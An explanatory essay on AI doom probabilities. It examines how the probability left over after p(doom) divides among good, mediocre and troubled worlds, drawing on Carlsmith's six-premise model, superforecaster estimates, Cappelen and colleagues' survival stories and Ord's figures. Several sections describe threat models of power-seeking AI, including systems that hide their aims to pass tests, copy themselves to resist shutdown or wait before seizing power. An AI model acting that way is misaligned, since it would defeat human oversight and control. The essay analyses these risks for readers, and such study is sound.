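# What AI doom probabilities leave unsaid: how the remaining probability divides between good, mediocre and troubled worlds

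## What a doom probability says and what it does not

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to catastrophe, however that person defines catastrophe. It is usually a single percentage. The term began as shorthand on internet forums and among AI researchers, and it spread after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. In autumn 2026, the economics columnist Harford (2026) called it "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*. Scientists, company executives and forecasters all give such figures, which vary widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reproduces a 2022 survey in which experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

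A p(doom) is a subjective probability that expresses how strongly someone believes an AI catastrophe will happen. Other risk estimates have a firmer basis. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate the paths of asteroids. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) argues that neither method works for extinction through AI, because nothing like it has happened before and no one has a theory from which to deduce the odds. The paper concludes that these probabilities are guesses and that policymakers should treat them as such. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a forecasting panel on AI. Their criticism applies equally to the rest of the probability, since if someone's 10% for doom is a guess, so is the other 90% and any attempt to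 divide it.

That other 90% is the remainder, or 100% minus p(doom). The outcomes it covers depend on the event, deadline and conditions the speaker had in mind.

### The event, the deadline and the conditions

Human extinction is the death of every person. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, uses "doom" in this sense. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he spoke of "the last human drawing the last breath". In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human values govern the world, whether or not people survive. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would qualify, even if humans ran it and nobody died when it began.

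The table sorts six imagined worlds under each definition.

| World | Extinction | AI takeover | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills everyone | doom | remainder | doom |
| AI systems rule permanently, and people live on in comfort | remainder | doom | usually doom |
| A human dictatorship uses AI to hold the whole world forever | remainder | remainder | doom |
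| An AI accident kills millions, and the world recovers | remainder | remainder | remainder |
| No one builds advanced AI, and life in 2100 is much like today's | remainder | remainder | remainder |
| AI helps to cure most diseases, and people everywhere share the gains | remainder | remainder | remainder |

Existential catastrophe is the broadest of these categories, and it includes outcomes that most people would rank far apart. In one, AI systems kill everyone and use the planet for raw material. In another, people gradually lose control of their institutions to AI systems, no one dies of it, and everyone born afterwards lives a very good life, but humanity never spreads beyond Earth. Under total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, the second future might count as a loss of 99.99% of what humanity could have had. Someone who sees no great loss in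 people never coming into existence would call it a fairly good future, and would worry much more about permanent tyranny or suffering on a huge scale. Both outcomes can count towards the same p(doom), so two people who agree on 30% may need quite different policies, because what stops a machine from killing people may do little against a slow and peaceful loss of control.

A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post about objections by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, says the biggest problem with the term is that it can mean takeover, extinction or the loss of value. Combining these matters less if any AI strong enough to take control would also kill everyone, and some researchers do argue that advanced AI makes outcomes between the extremes unlikely. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, avoided the ambiguity by publishing separate probabilities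 for separate events.

Few public estimates are defined that carefully, and reporters often supply the missing definition themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, has given a range of 10% to 20%. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described this as the odds of "AI-driven catastrophe", while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, published the same week, described it as the chance that AI causes human extinction. Hinton's newer figure is clearer. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he told the BBC a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

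Deadlines also change when estimates are repeated. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems faithful to human intentions, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", or by about September 2036. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that this was his personal view, not endorsed by Anthropic, and that he considered the risk from present models low. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the period to "this decade", although the article itself had it right. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, changed the deadline to 2030. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. The chance would be lower still if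 most of the danger lies in systems that do not exist yet, as Hubinger's remark about present models suggests.

The conditions attached to a doom probability matter most for the remaining probability, but speakers state them least often. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists some of the things the term can mean: that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that everyone dies soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy adds that a person who thinks today's methods will fail, but that real general intelligence would be hard to control, can consistently give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

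Two people can give the same doom probability while disagreeing about whether superintelligence will be built. Suppose Anna gives a 25% chance that anyone builds it this century, and a 40% chance of extinction if someone does. Ben is certain that it will be built and gives a 10% chance of extinction when it arrives. Leaving aside extinction through weaker AI, both put the probability of extinction at 10%. Anna's remaining 90% consists of a 75% chance that superintelligence isn't built and a 15% chance that it is built and humanity survives. Ben's remaining 90% consists entirely of worlds where humanity survives superintelligence. Anna is much more afraid of the technology than Ben is, but she also expects a much more ordinary century.

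Yudkowsky objects that even careful speakers give a p(doom) without saying what they assume people will do about the risk. In the thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he asks for the probability of doom conditional on action, and he would rather hear which minimum policy someone thinks would prevent extinction. A p(doom) of 10% from someone who expects governments to halt dangerous projects is a very different forecast from 10% given no intervention.

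### What fills the remainder

The remaining probability can therefore include worlds in which no one builds advanced AI, worlds in which AI arrives and life goes on much as it does now, bad worlds that fall just outside the speaker's definition of doom, and excellent ones. People disagree about the proportions at least as much as they disagree about doom. One commenter on Hanania's article argues that much of the probability of survival comes from AI never becoming superhuman, so either everyone dies or not much changes. The commenter doubts that there are many futures in which a benevolent machine helps everyone. Another commenter says that some optimistic forecasts may already assume that governments will ban or restrict the technology. Such a forecast does not support leaving AI unregulated, because it depends on regulation.

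Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a recent project that ties forecasts to observable events. AI systems make the forecasts, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting accuracy, takes part in the project. The questions range from AI disasters that cost a billion pounds or kill a thousand people to ones that kill a tenth of the world's population. The AI forecasters put the chance of a disaster of the largest kind at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They put the chance of catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. If both 2050 figures refer to the same threshold, the probability of no AI catastrophe includes more than 3.5 percentage points for worlds in which a war, a pandemic or something else has killed hundreds of millions of people.

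These are forecasts by AI systems about AI, and Harford passes them on only "for what it's worth". The design is still useful because the smaller thresholds give some detail about the bad worlds that a p(doom) leaves out. However, all the thresholds measure losses, so they don't distinguish a dull future from a splendid one.

Telling those apart requires terms for how good they are. A flourishing world survives and achieves most of what a good future could offer, by some stated standard. A mediocre world is tolerable or even pleasant but falls far short of what was possible. A troubled world survives with serious lasting harm or danger, such as repression, large AI accidents or a continuing risk of war and pandemics. These categories apply whether or not advanced AI arrives. A century without it could be troubled, mediocre or, by a modest enough standard, flourishing. The comfortable, Earthbound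 humanity of the earlier example could likewise count as an existential catastrophe or a flourishing world, depending on the standard.

### Amodei's 25% and 75%

The clearest public example of assigning all the remaining probability to good outcomes comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At a conference in Washington in September 2025, Jim VandeHei, chief executive of the news site Axios, asked him for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

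The two figures, 25% for a very bad outcome and 75% for a very good one, add up to 100%. Taken literally, they leave no probability for a world that is mediocre or troubled, or one in which AI disappoints. This is a two-peaked forecast, which puts nearly all the probability on very good or very bad outcomes. A 25% chance of disaster on its own implies only a 75% chance of no disaster, not a 75% chance of a very good outcome. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* read the answer that way. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, which quoted both halves, described a future "75% brilliant and 25% broken".

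A spoken reply on a stage is weak evidence of a considered forecast, and Amodei may have been rounding. His later remarks point in the same direction, though. In a Bloomberg interview of June 2026, transcribed in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he predicted a "much, much better world" if humanity gets through the present period, and said he was increasingly optimistic that it would. The summary accompanying the transcript gives his estimate of disaster as a 10–25% chance of "civilizational collapse". That is more specific than things going badly, and it need not mean extinction, although Axios had explained p(doom) in 2025 as the chance that AI destroys humanity.

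Amodei's warnings about work are harder to fit into a two-way split. Axios recalled in the same report that he had said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and Windows Central adds that he saw unemployment possibly reaching 10% to 20%. A country with 20% unemployment has not collapsed, but few of its citizens would say that things were going really, really well. Amodei may think of mass unemployment as a passing stage on the way to the better world. If so, the 75% also depends on a forecast that governments and companies will manage the transition, and he gave no probability for that.

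A year later, the probability of catastrophe was circulating without the probability of the other outcomes. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 100 million views, and Hubinger published his estimate in support of it. Lichtenberg counted at least four earlier warnings of this kind since 2023, and the two whose audiences he measured had reached far fewer people. His article repeats Hubinger's and Hinton's odds but does not report what either man expects if the worst does not happen. Axios listed the figures of Hubinger, Hinton, Elon Musk and Amodei together, and quoted Amodei's 25% but not his 75%. Scripps News asked how software could kill 8.3 billion people within a decade, and Shendruk asked what authority the 10% had. Both questions are reasonable, but they are about catastrophe,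 which has the smaller share of the probability.

Harford came closer to the larger part with a story about a maker of mainframe computers. Its planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second, but never seriously asked what form the computing would take. Even a perfectly accurate forecast might have misled them, because much of the demand went to laptops and game consoles. Someone with a perfectly accurate p(doom) would be in a similar position.

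The comparisons that writers use to explain p(doom) also imply, apparently by accident, that life will go on as before if the worst does not happen. Axios likened a 10% risk to a Boeing safety chief telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. TechRadar likened Amodei's 25% to a car that explodes one time in four when the driver turns the key. International Business Times quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio comparing the current path to Russian roulette. These comparisons convey the size of the risk well, but their good outcomes are only that the plane lands, the car starts and the player survives. Amodei's 75% was for a world transformed for the better.

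## The remainder in Carlsmith's six-step model of power-seeking AI

Unlike Amodei, who did not explain his two percentages, Carlsmith (2021) wrote out the reasoning behind his estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* A philosopher then working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, he split one route to existential catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to reach about 5% by 2070. The paper is not about the other 95%, but its numbers also give the probability that each premise fails, so they can be used to divide up the other 95%.

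### The machines he had in mind

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It has agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if it can use this model to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or if people tried to switch it off.

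AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is a planner in this sense, but its model covers only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. A program that writes a good business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it writes the plan to further its objectives. Carlsmith deliberately chose criteria that a system can meet without matching humans at everything, and he warned that some systems that meet them might pose little threat.

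Carlsmith worries that a capable AI planner whose objectives have gone wrong may try to gain and keep power, because money, computers and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any objective. This would differ from an ordinary technological accident, such as a reactor meltdown, since the system might try to stop the clean-up.

### The six premises and the worlds where they fail

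Each premise assumes that the ones before it are true. The first is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. Carlsmith gave this 65%, based on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. The remaining 35% covers worlds where they can't be built affordably by then. In these worlds, the technology may have stalled, a war may have set it back, or the systems may become feasible soon after 2070.

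Carlsmith gave 80% to the second premise, that people will have strong incentives to build APS systems once they can. He was unsure whether planning and strategic awareness are as useful as they look, because collections of specialised programs might do the same work. Multiplying the 65% he gave the first premise by the 20% chance that the second fails gives 13% of the total. Some of these worlds may still have heavily automated economies, because Carlsmith took it for granted that people will want to automate advanced tasks one way or another, and other kinds of AI would be "basically the only game in town".

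The third premise matters most. It holds that building an APS system that won't seek power in unintended ways in any situation it actually meets is much harder than building one that will, but that still looks attractive to use. Carlsmith gave this a 40% probability. He expected perfect alignment to be very difficult, but he was less sure how hard it would be to align a system well enough for the conditions it would actually face. Developers would have decades to work on the problem, training could remove much of the power-seeking they can observe, and testing would expose many faults before release. A system might hide its aims to pass the tests, though he thought that required a fairly specific pattern of motives.

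The 60% chance that this premise fails accounts for 31.2% of the total probability. It includes worlds where building aligned systems is easy and worlds where it is only somewhat harder than building misaligned ones. Some of these worlds are still unsafe, because "aligned" here means only that a system doesn't seek power in ways its makers did not intend. An AI system that helps a dictator seize a country, exactly as the dictator asked, counts as aligned.

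Carlsmith gave 65% to the next premise, that some APS systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars. For comparison, he cites figures of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, $770 billion for the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. He thought the premise might fail because earlier, smaller accidents would make people more careful, because the systems might have limited abilities or short-term goals, or because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on this scale. Worlds where the earlier premises hold but this one fails make up 7.3% of the total. Dangerous systems are tempting to build in all of these worlds, and some could suffer several hundred billion dollars of damage without reaching $1 trillion.

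Carlsmith gave 40% to the fifth premise, that the power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. The other 60% amounts to 8.1% of the total probability, and he describes two different ways it could go. In one, AI systems steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and people contain each failure, even as the failures get worse. Governments pass laws and sign agreements, and a frightening enough incident might bring worldwide bans on some kinds of system. Nuclear accidents had a comparable effect on nuclear power in the United States.

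In the other, people cannot remove the AI system and end up sharing power with it. It might have made so many copies of itself that destroying them would mean shutting down the internet, or it might control weapons that make further fighting too costly. Carlsmith thought things would probably be "quite dire" by then. He also questioned whether the arrangement would last, since a system with long-term goals and some power would have reason to keep seeking more.

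The last premise is that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith put at 95%. The other 5% covers the possibility that the AI systems in charge would create something valuable, perhaps because they converged on good values or were conscious and happy themselves. He doubted that intelligence leads to good values. Worlds where humans are permanently disempowered without an existential catastrophe make up 0.3% of the total probability.

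### What the numbers add up to

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same six premises to superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions. Open Philanthropy paid for the exercise. Their combined estimates were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. The table divides the probability in the same way for both sets of figures.

| State of the world by 2070 | Report of 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
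|---|---|---|
| No one can affordably build APS systems | 35% | 20% |
| People can build them but lack strong incentives to | 13% | 8% |
| Safe APS systems are not much harder to build than dangerous ones | 31.2% | 30.2% |
| They are much harder to build, but power-seeking causes less than $1 trillion of damage | 7.3% | 31.3% |
| Power-seeking causes more than $1 trillion of damage, without permanent disempowerment | 8.1% | 9.9% |
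| AI permanently disempowers humanity, and this is not an existential catastrophe | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AI permanently disempowers humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The decimals come from multiplication and don't imply precision. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the final figure ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The other rows are at least as uncertain.

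The 2021 column gives an 8.1% chance that power-seeking AI does more than $1 trillion of damage but humanity keeps at least some of its power. That is about 1.6 times the headline 5% chance of existential catastrophe. The remainder includes both these worlds and worlds in which nothing went wrong.

Carlsmith revised his overall estimate in May 2022, to more than 10%, but published only the new total, which doesn't determine how the remaining probability changed. Certainty that APS systems will be affordable by 2070 would raise the old product to only 7.9%, so he must have raised at least one later premise. If he had doubled the chance that safe systems are much harder to build, from 40% to 80%, the product would be 10.3%, and the chance of a badly damaged but surviving world would also double, to 16.2%. If he had instead doubled the chance that major damage grows into permanent disempowerment,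 the product would again be 10.3%, but the chance of a damaged, surviving world would fall to 2.7%, one-sixth of the chance in the first case.

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the early steps. Their figures give a 41.8% chance that APS systems will be affordable and in demand, with safe ones much harder to build than dangerous ones, compared with 20.8% from his. But they were more optimistic about the later steps. In most of those worlds they expected no trillion-dollar damage, and where it did occur they thought it would almost never lead to permanent disempowerment. Much of their optimism therefore depends on people responding well, or on the systems behaving better than their design would suggest, rather than on alignment being easy.

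The superforecasters also put slightly more probability than Carlsmith did on a world that suffers the damage and survives, 9.9% against 8.1%. Someone comparing only the chances of doom would conclude that they saw much less danger than he did.

The superforecasters put the probability that all six premises are true at 1%, although the group's estimates for the individual premises multiply to 0.2%. The figures can differ without anyone having made a mistake, because combining a group's answers to each question separately loses the connections between each forecaster's answers. If one forecaster gives two premises 90% each and another gives both 10%, the average for each premise is 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. But the forecasters' own products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. The right-hand column is therefore a rough guide to what the group thought, and it probably puts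 too little on the last row.

The largest disagreement is over the sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. This is a question about values, and the superforecasters gave it only a 40% chance, while Carlsmith gave it 95%. Applying their 40% to his 5.4% chance of disempowerment would cut his p(doom) to 2.2% without making an AI takeover any less likely. The remainder would grow by 2.9 percentage points, all of them worlds in which humans have permanently lost power to AI.

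Carlsmith wrote in 2023 that he had moved somewhat towards the superforecasters' lower figure, but not heavily, because their written arguments had not changed his mind and their record on long-range questions is less proven. He also already knew that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does.

### Other dangers, later dates and better worlds

Carlsmith estimated the probability of one kind of catastrophe by one deadline, so every other catastrophe falls into one of the rows for survival. If terrorists release an engineered virus that kills everyone in 2050, before anyone has built an APS system, the first premise fails and the outcome counts towards the 35%. If a small group uses obedient AI to set up a permanent dictatorship, that may count towards the 31.2%. Carlsmith noted that he had left out cases in which AI empowers the wrong people and cases in which faulty AI causes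 a catastrophe without seeking power. Toby Ord, the philosopher whose definition of existential catastrophe he adopted, estimated the risks from AI and several other dangers separately.

Carlsmith says that a deadline later than 2070 would raise his figure. If APS systems were certain to become feasible at some point and the later premises kept the same odds, the 35% of worlds without such systems in 2070 would have a 7.9% chance of the same catastrophe afterwards, which adds roughly 2.8 percentage points. Some misaligned systems might also be in use by 2070 and still be behaving well. He points out that a system with long-term goals may have reason to wait until open power-seeking is worth the risk.

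The superforecasters' answers to two further questions also suggest that they expected much of the risk to come after 2070. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI as capable as a person across most tasks, will exist by 2070. If it does, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, more than twice their 1% for the six premises by 2070. The comparison is loose because the questions don't use the same definitions.

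None of the six premises concerns how good a surviving world is. The sixth involves a value judgement, but only about worlds where AI has already disempowered humanity. The 31.2% could include a world in which well-behaved AI cures most diseases, and another in which it earns a great deal for a few companies and changes little for anyone else. The appendix to the report restates the argument in what Carlsmith calls positive terms, with "we'll be fine" as his example, and arrives at a probability of about 95%. He was testing whether the wording affected his estimates, not forecasting how good the future would be, and the 95% includes worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage without disempowering humanity.

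*Beyond Catastrophe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises the report's rigour but objects that it covers only half the picture, because it neglects the "symmetrical possibility" of a future that aligned AI actively guides towards flourishing. This is a little harsh on Carlsmith, who set out to examine a single argument and said at the start that there are many ways to be excited about AI. The objection applies better to anyone who reads Carlsmith's 95% as the chance of that good future. The full picture also includes outcomes other than catastrophe and flourishing, since by his numbers at least 35% of the probability lies in worlds with no APS systems, where neither need happen.

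### The trouble with multiplying

Multiplying many probabilities tends to produce a small number, and critics suspect this happens even when the conclusion is likely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith himself described three versions of the problem. People may find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. A forecaster estimating whether humanity recovers from a trillion dollars of AI damage should picture a world where warnings and safeguards have already failed, but may picture the present one instead. People are also reluctant to give any single claim a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% can't give a six-premise argument more than 53%, or a ten-premise argument more than 35%, however strong the evidence. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific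 curiosity, even if there is no strong incentive to build one.

Carlsmith accepted the last point outright, which makes his product a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and he suggested adding a percentage point or two. On the other two, he answered that a single overall guess has its own bias, because it can hide how many separate things must go wrong. He also tried a shorter version with three premises, giving 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the dangerous ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product was again about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

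Adding premises may distort a p(doom), but it gives more information about the remainder. The shorter version puts 18.2% on worlds where dangerous systems are much easier to build and humanity still avoids catastrophe, but it cannot separate the worlds that suffered enormous damage from the worlds that suffered none.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a different objection, about how the report frames its question. It argues that the report asks whether humanity avoids catastrophe, when it should have asked whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The reviewer thinks this framing may lead Carlsmith and his readers to underestimate the risk, and compares the concern to Soares's view that the risk might be better divided into many separate ways to fail than into one chain of conditions that must all hold.

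If lasting safety requires three achievements, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, humanity has only a 34% chance of reaching it. Not all of the other 66% is doom, because a world can go without lasting safety for a long time before anything terrible happens. But the example shows that the bias can run in either direction, since the same reluctance to give high probabilities now makes safety look unlikely. In the 2021 column, the 35% of worlds without APS systems and the 7.3% in which dangerous systems have so far done limited harm reach 2070 without lasting safety, so they still face the danger.

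### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines how humanity might survive AI. It begins with a two-premise argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise fails, and the paper describes two ways each can fail. The first fails if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau) or if humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). The second fails if the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy us (alignment) or if people can reliably detect and disable any system whose goals do give it a reason (oversight).

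The paper treats these as four layers of protection, each with holes, so doom happens only if all four fail. It calculates the probability of doom by multiplying the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. It does this for several imaginary characters, and the same calculations show where each of them expects survival to come from.

| Outcome | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
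|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 9% | 25% | 18% | 28.5% | 9% |
| Alignment | 0.9% | 12.5% | 36% | 13.3% | 8.1% |
| Oversight | 0.09% | 6.3% | 14.4% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Doom | 0.01% | 6.3% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues use these figures to show how widely p(doom) can range when people disagree about each layer, and to argue that a risk of at least 5% is hard to avoid. Someone who gives plateaus an 80% chance still has to give alignment or oversight a 75% chance of working without a plateau to keep p(doom) at 5%. They consider the strong optimist unreasonable, because each way of surviving faces serious obstacles. A ban would need worldwide agreement from rivals who each stand to gain by breaking it. Alignment has to overcome competition for resources and for control. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for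 thousands of years, because small risks add up.

The strong optimist gives humanity a 99.99% chance of surviving, but 99 of those percentage points are worlds in which AI never becomes extremely powerful. Even the moderate optimist gives such worlds 75%, and gives less than 19% to humanity surviving alongside extremely powerful AI. A very low p(doom) can therefore come from doubting that AI will become extremely powerful, which is nearly the opposite of Amodei's reason for optimism.

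Other philosophers have challenged the figures and the method. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have not shown that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. If he is right, alignment deserves a higher probability, and raising it from 50% to 90% would cut the moderate optimist's p(doom) from 6.3% to 1.3%. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) welcomes the reversal of the usual starting point, so that a decision-maker assumes AI will destroy humanity and then looks for ways humanity might be saved. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied to their critics and revisited several of the original arguments, beginning with the claim that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

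The four stories classify survival by its cause, and the same cause can lead to very different lives. The paper's definition of survival rules out extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It includes worlds where AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. The alignment story requires only that AI systems don't want to destroy us. Cappelen and colleagues give examples in which machines care only about obscure mathematics, are worshipped as gods, or take over the Earth while some people escape to Mars. In another example, AI keeps humanity in something like a wildlife refuge. They concede in a footnote that the refuge may not fully count as survival, since people there might have very little autonomy.

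People might agree to ban research after careful public debate, or rulers might impose a ban to protect their own positions. A ban could also follow an accident. The preprint suggests that if AI wiped out half of humanity, the survivors would surely ban it for good. That world would count as a cultural plateau, and so as a success in the calculation. For readers who care about such losses, the preprint suggests replacing p(doom) with "P(gloom)", the chance that AI kills millions of people or more, but does not estimate it.

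## How the definition of catastrophe changes the remainder

Cappelen and colleagues could count the death of half of humanity as a kind of survival because of how they defined catastrophe. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used a different definition, which Carlsmith adopted. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about dangers to humanity's whole future, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10. Some writers repeat these figures as the odds of extinction, but Ord's estimates cover more than extinction. The remaining 5 in 6 therefore includes fewer terrible worlds than those writers imply, though it is still far from a 5 in 6 chance of a good future.

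### How Ord built his 1 in 6

Ord gave a separate estimate for each danger. Michael Aird, an existential risk researcher, collected most of them in a database of published estimates (Aird 2020) and discussed others in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

| Cause of existential catastrophe by 2120 | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
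| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity, including dystopian scenarios and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |

These rows add up to about 19%. The overall chance should be a little lower, because humanity can lose its future only once. If the dangers were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 17.8%, close to Ord's overall estimate of 1 in 6, or 16.7%. The remaining difference is not meaningful with figures this rounded. Ord wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and changing the AI row alone by that much would put the total anywhere from about 12% to 36%. Aird suspected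 that even this implied too much precision for a subject with so little evidence.

Ord also assumed that people would respond to the dangers, and wrote that his risk estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed that effort would stay at today's level. The 5 in 6 therefore depends partly on safety work that nobody has done yet.

He explained the arithmetic for AI to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *#72*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He gave a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that, if they do, humanity is still in charge of its future after the transition. The 10% is the 50% multiplied by the 20% chance of losing control. The other 90% consists of 50 percentage points in which nobody builds such a system by 2120 and 40 in which somebody does and humans stay in charge. Humans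 can stay in charge and still govern badly, and any of the other dangers in the table could occur in either group.

It is also unclear which AI catastrophes the 1 in 10 covers. Aird lists several candidates, including systems that seize power for their own ends, systems that obey a malicious owner, and systems with no aims that upset the nuclear balance. Ord mostly discusses AI seizing control. He mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future run by AI systems as "other threats", but gives no separate figures for them. If the 1 in 10 excludes them, some AI catastrophes are counted in the row for other dangers or in no row, and subtracting 10% from 100% doesn't give the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe.

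James Fodor's *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that AI and engineered pandemics, the main reasons for Ord's high total, are far less dangerous than Ord contends. Aird's database gives Fodor's figure for existential risk from unaligned AI as 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's. Some of that gap comes from the definition, since Aird notes that Fodor estimated only one route to catastrophe, leaving out misuse and risks from competition. The definitions also differ for engineered pandemics, where Fodor's 0.0002% is for extinction and Ord's 1 in 30 is for existential catastrophe.

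### Catastrophes that leave people alive

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This could happen through extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". His 1 in 6 estimate therefore includes the chance of a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

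The introduction to the podcast nevertheless describes the 1 in 6 as the chance of humanity "being extinguished this century". *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) includes a table that presents Ord's estimates, including 1 in 10 for AI, as probabilities of human extinction. This wording overstates how likely Ord thought extinction was. It also distorts the remainder, because a reader who takes it literally has to include permanent collapse and permanent tyranny in the other 5 in 6, when Ord had already counted them in the 1 in 6. Readers can't correct the error by subtraction, because Ord sorted his estimates by cause and they don't show how much of the 1 in 6 is extinction.

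Disasters from which humanity recovers belong in the 5 in 6, however terrible they are. In *The Precipice*, a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Ord said the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, and perhaps a tenth of the people in the world, without causing civilisation to collapse. He did not think it had posed an existential risk. He guessed that humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war too, though he stressed that nobody knows. If he is right, the chance of such a war must be much higher than the 1 in 1,000 he gives for existential catastrophe from nuclear war. Suppose, for illustration, that the war has a 5% chance of happening this century and, if it happens, a one in fifty chance of permanently destroying humanity's potential. The existential risk is then Ord's 1 in 1,000, and the other 4.9 percentage points fall in the remainder.

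### Potential intact and potential fulfilled

Ord's 5 in 6 is the probability that humanity still has its potential in 2120. In the same interview, he compared humanity to an adolescent, strong enough to get into serious trouble but too impatient to think about the decades ahead. An adolescent who gets through the next few years unharmed can still waste the rest of their life, and humanity could still waste its potential after 2120.

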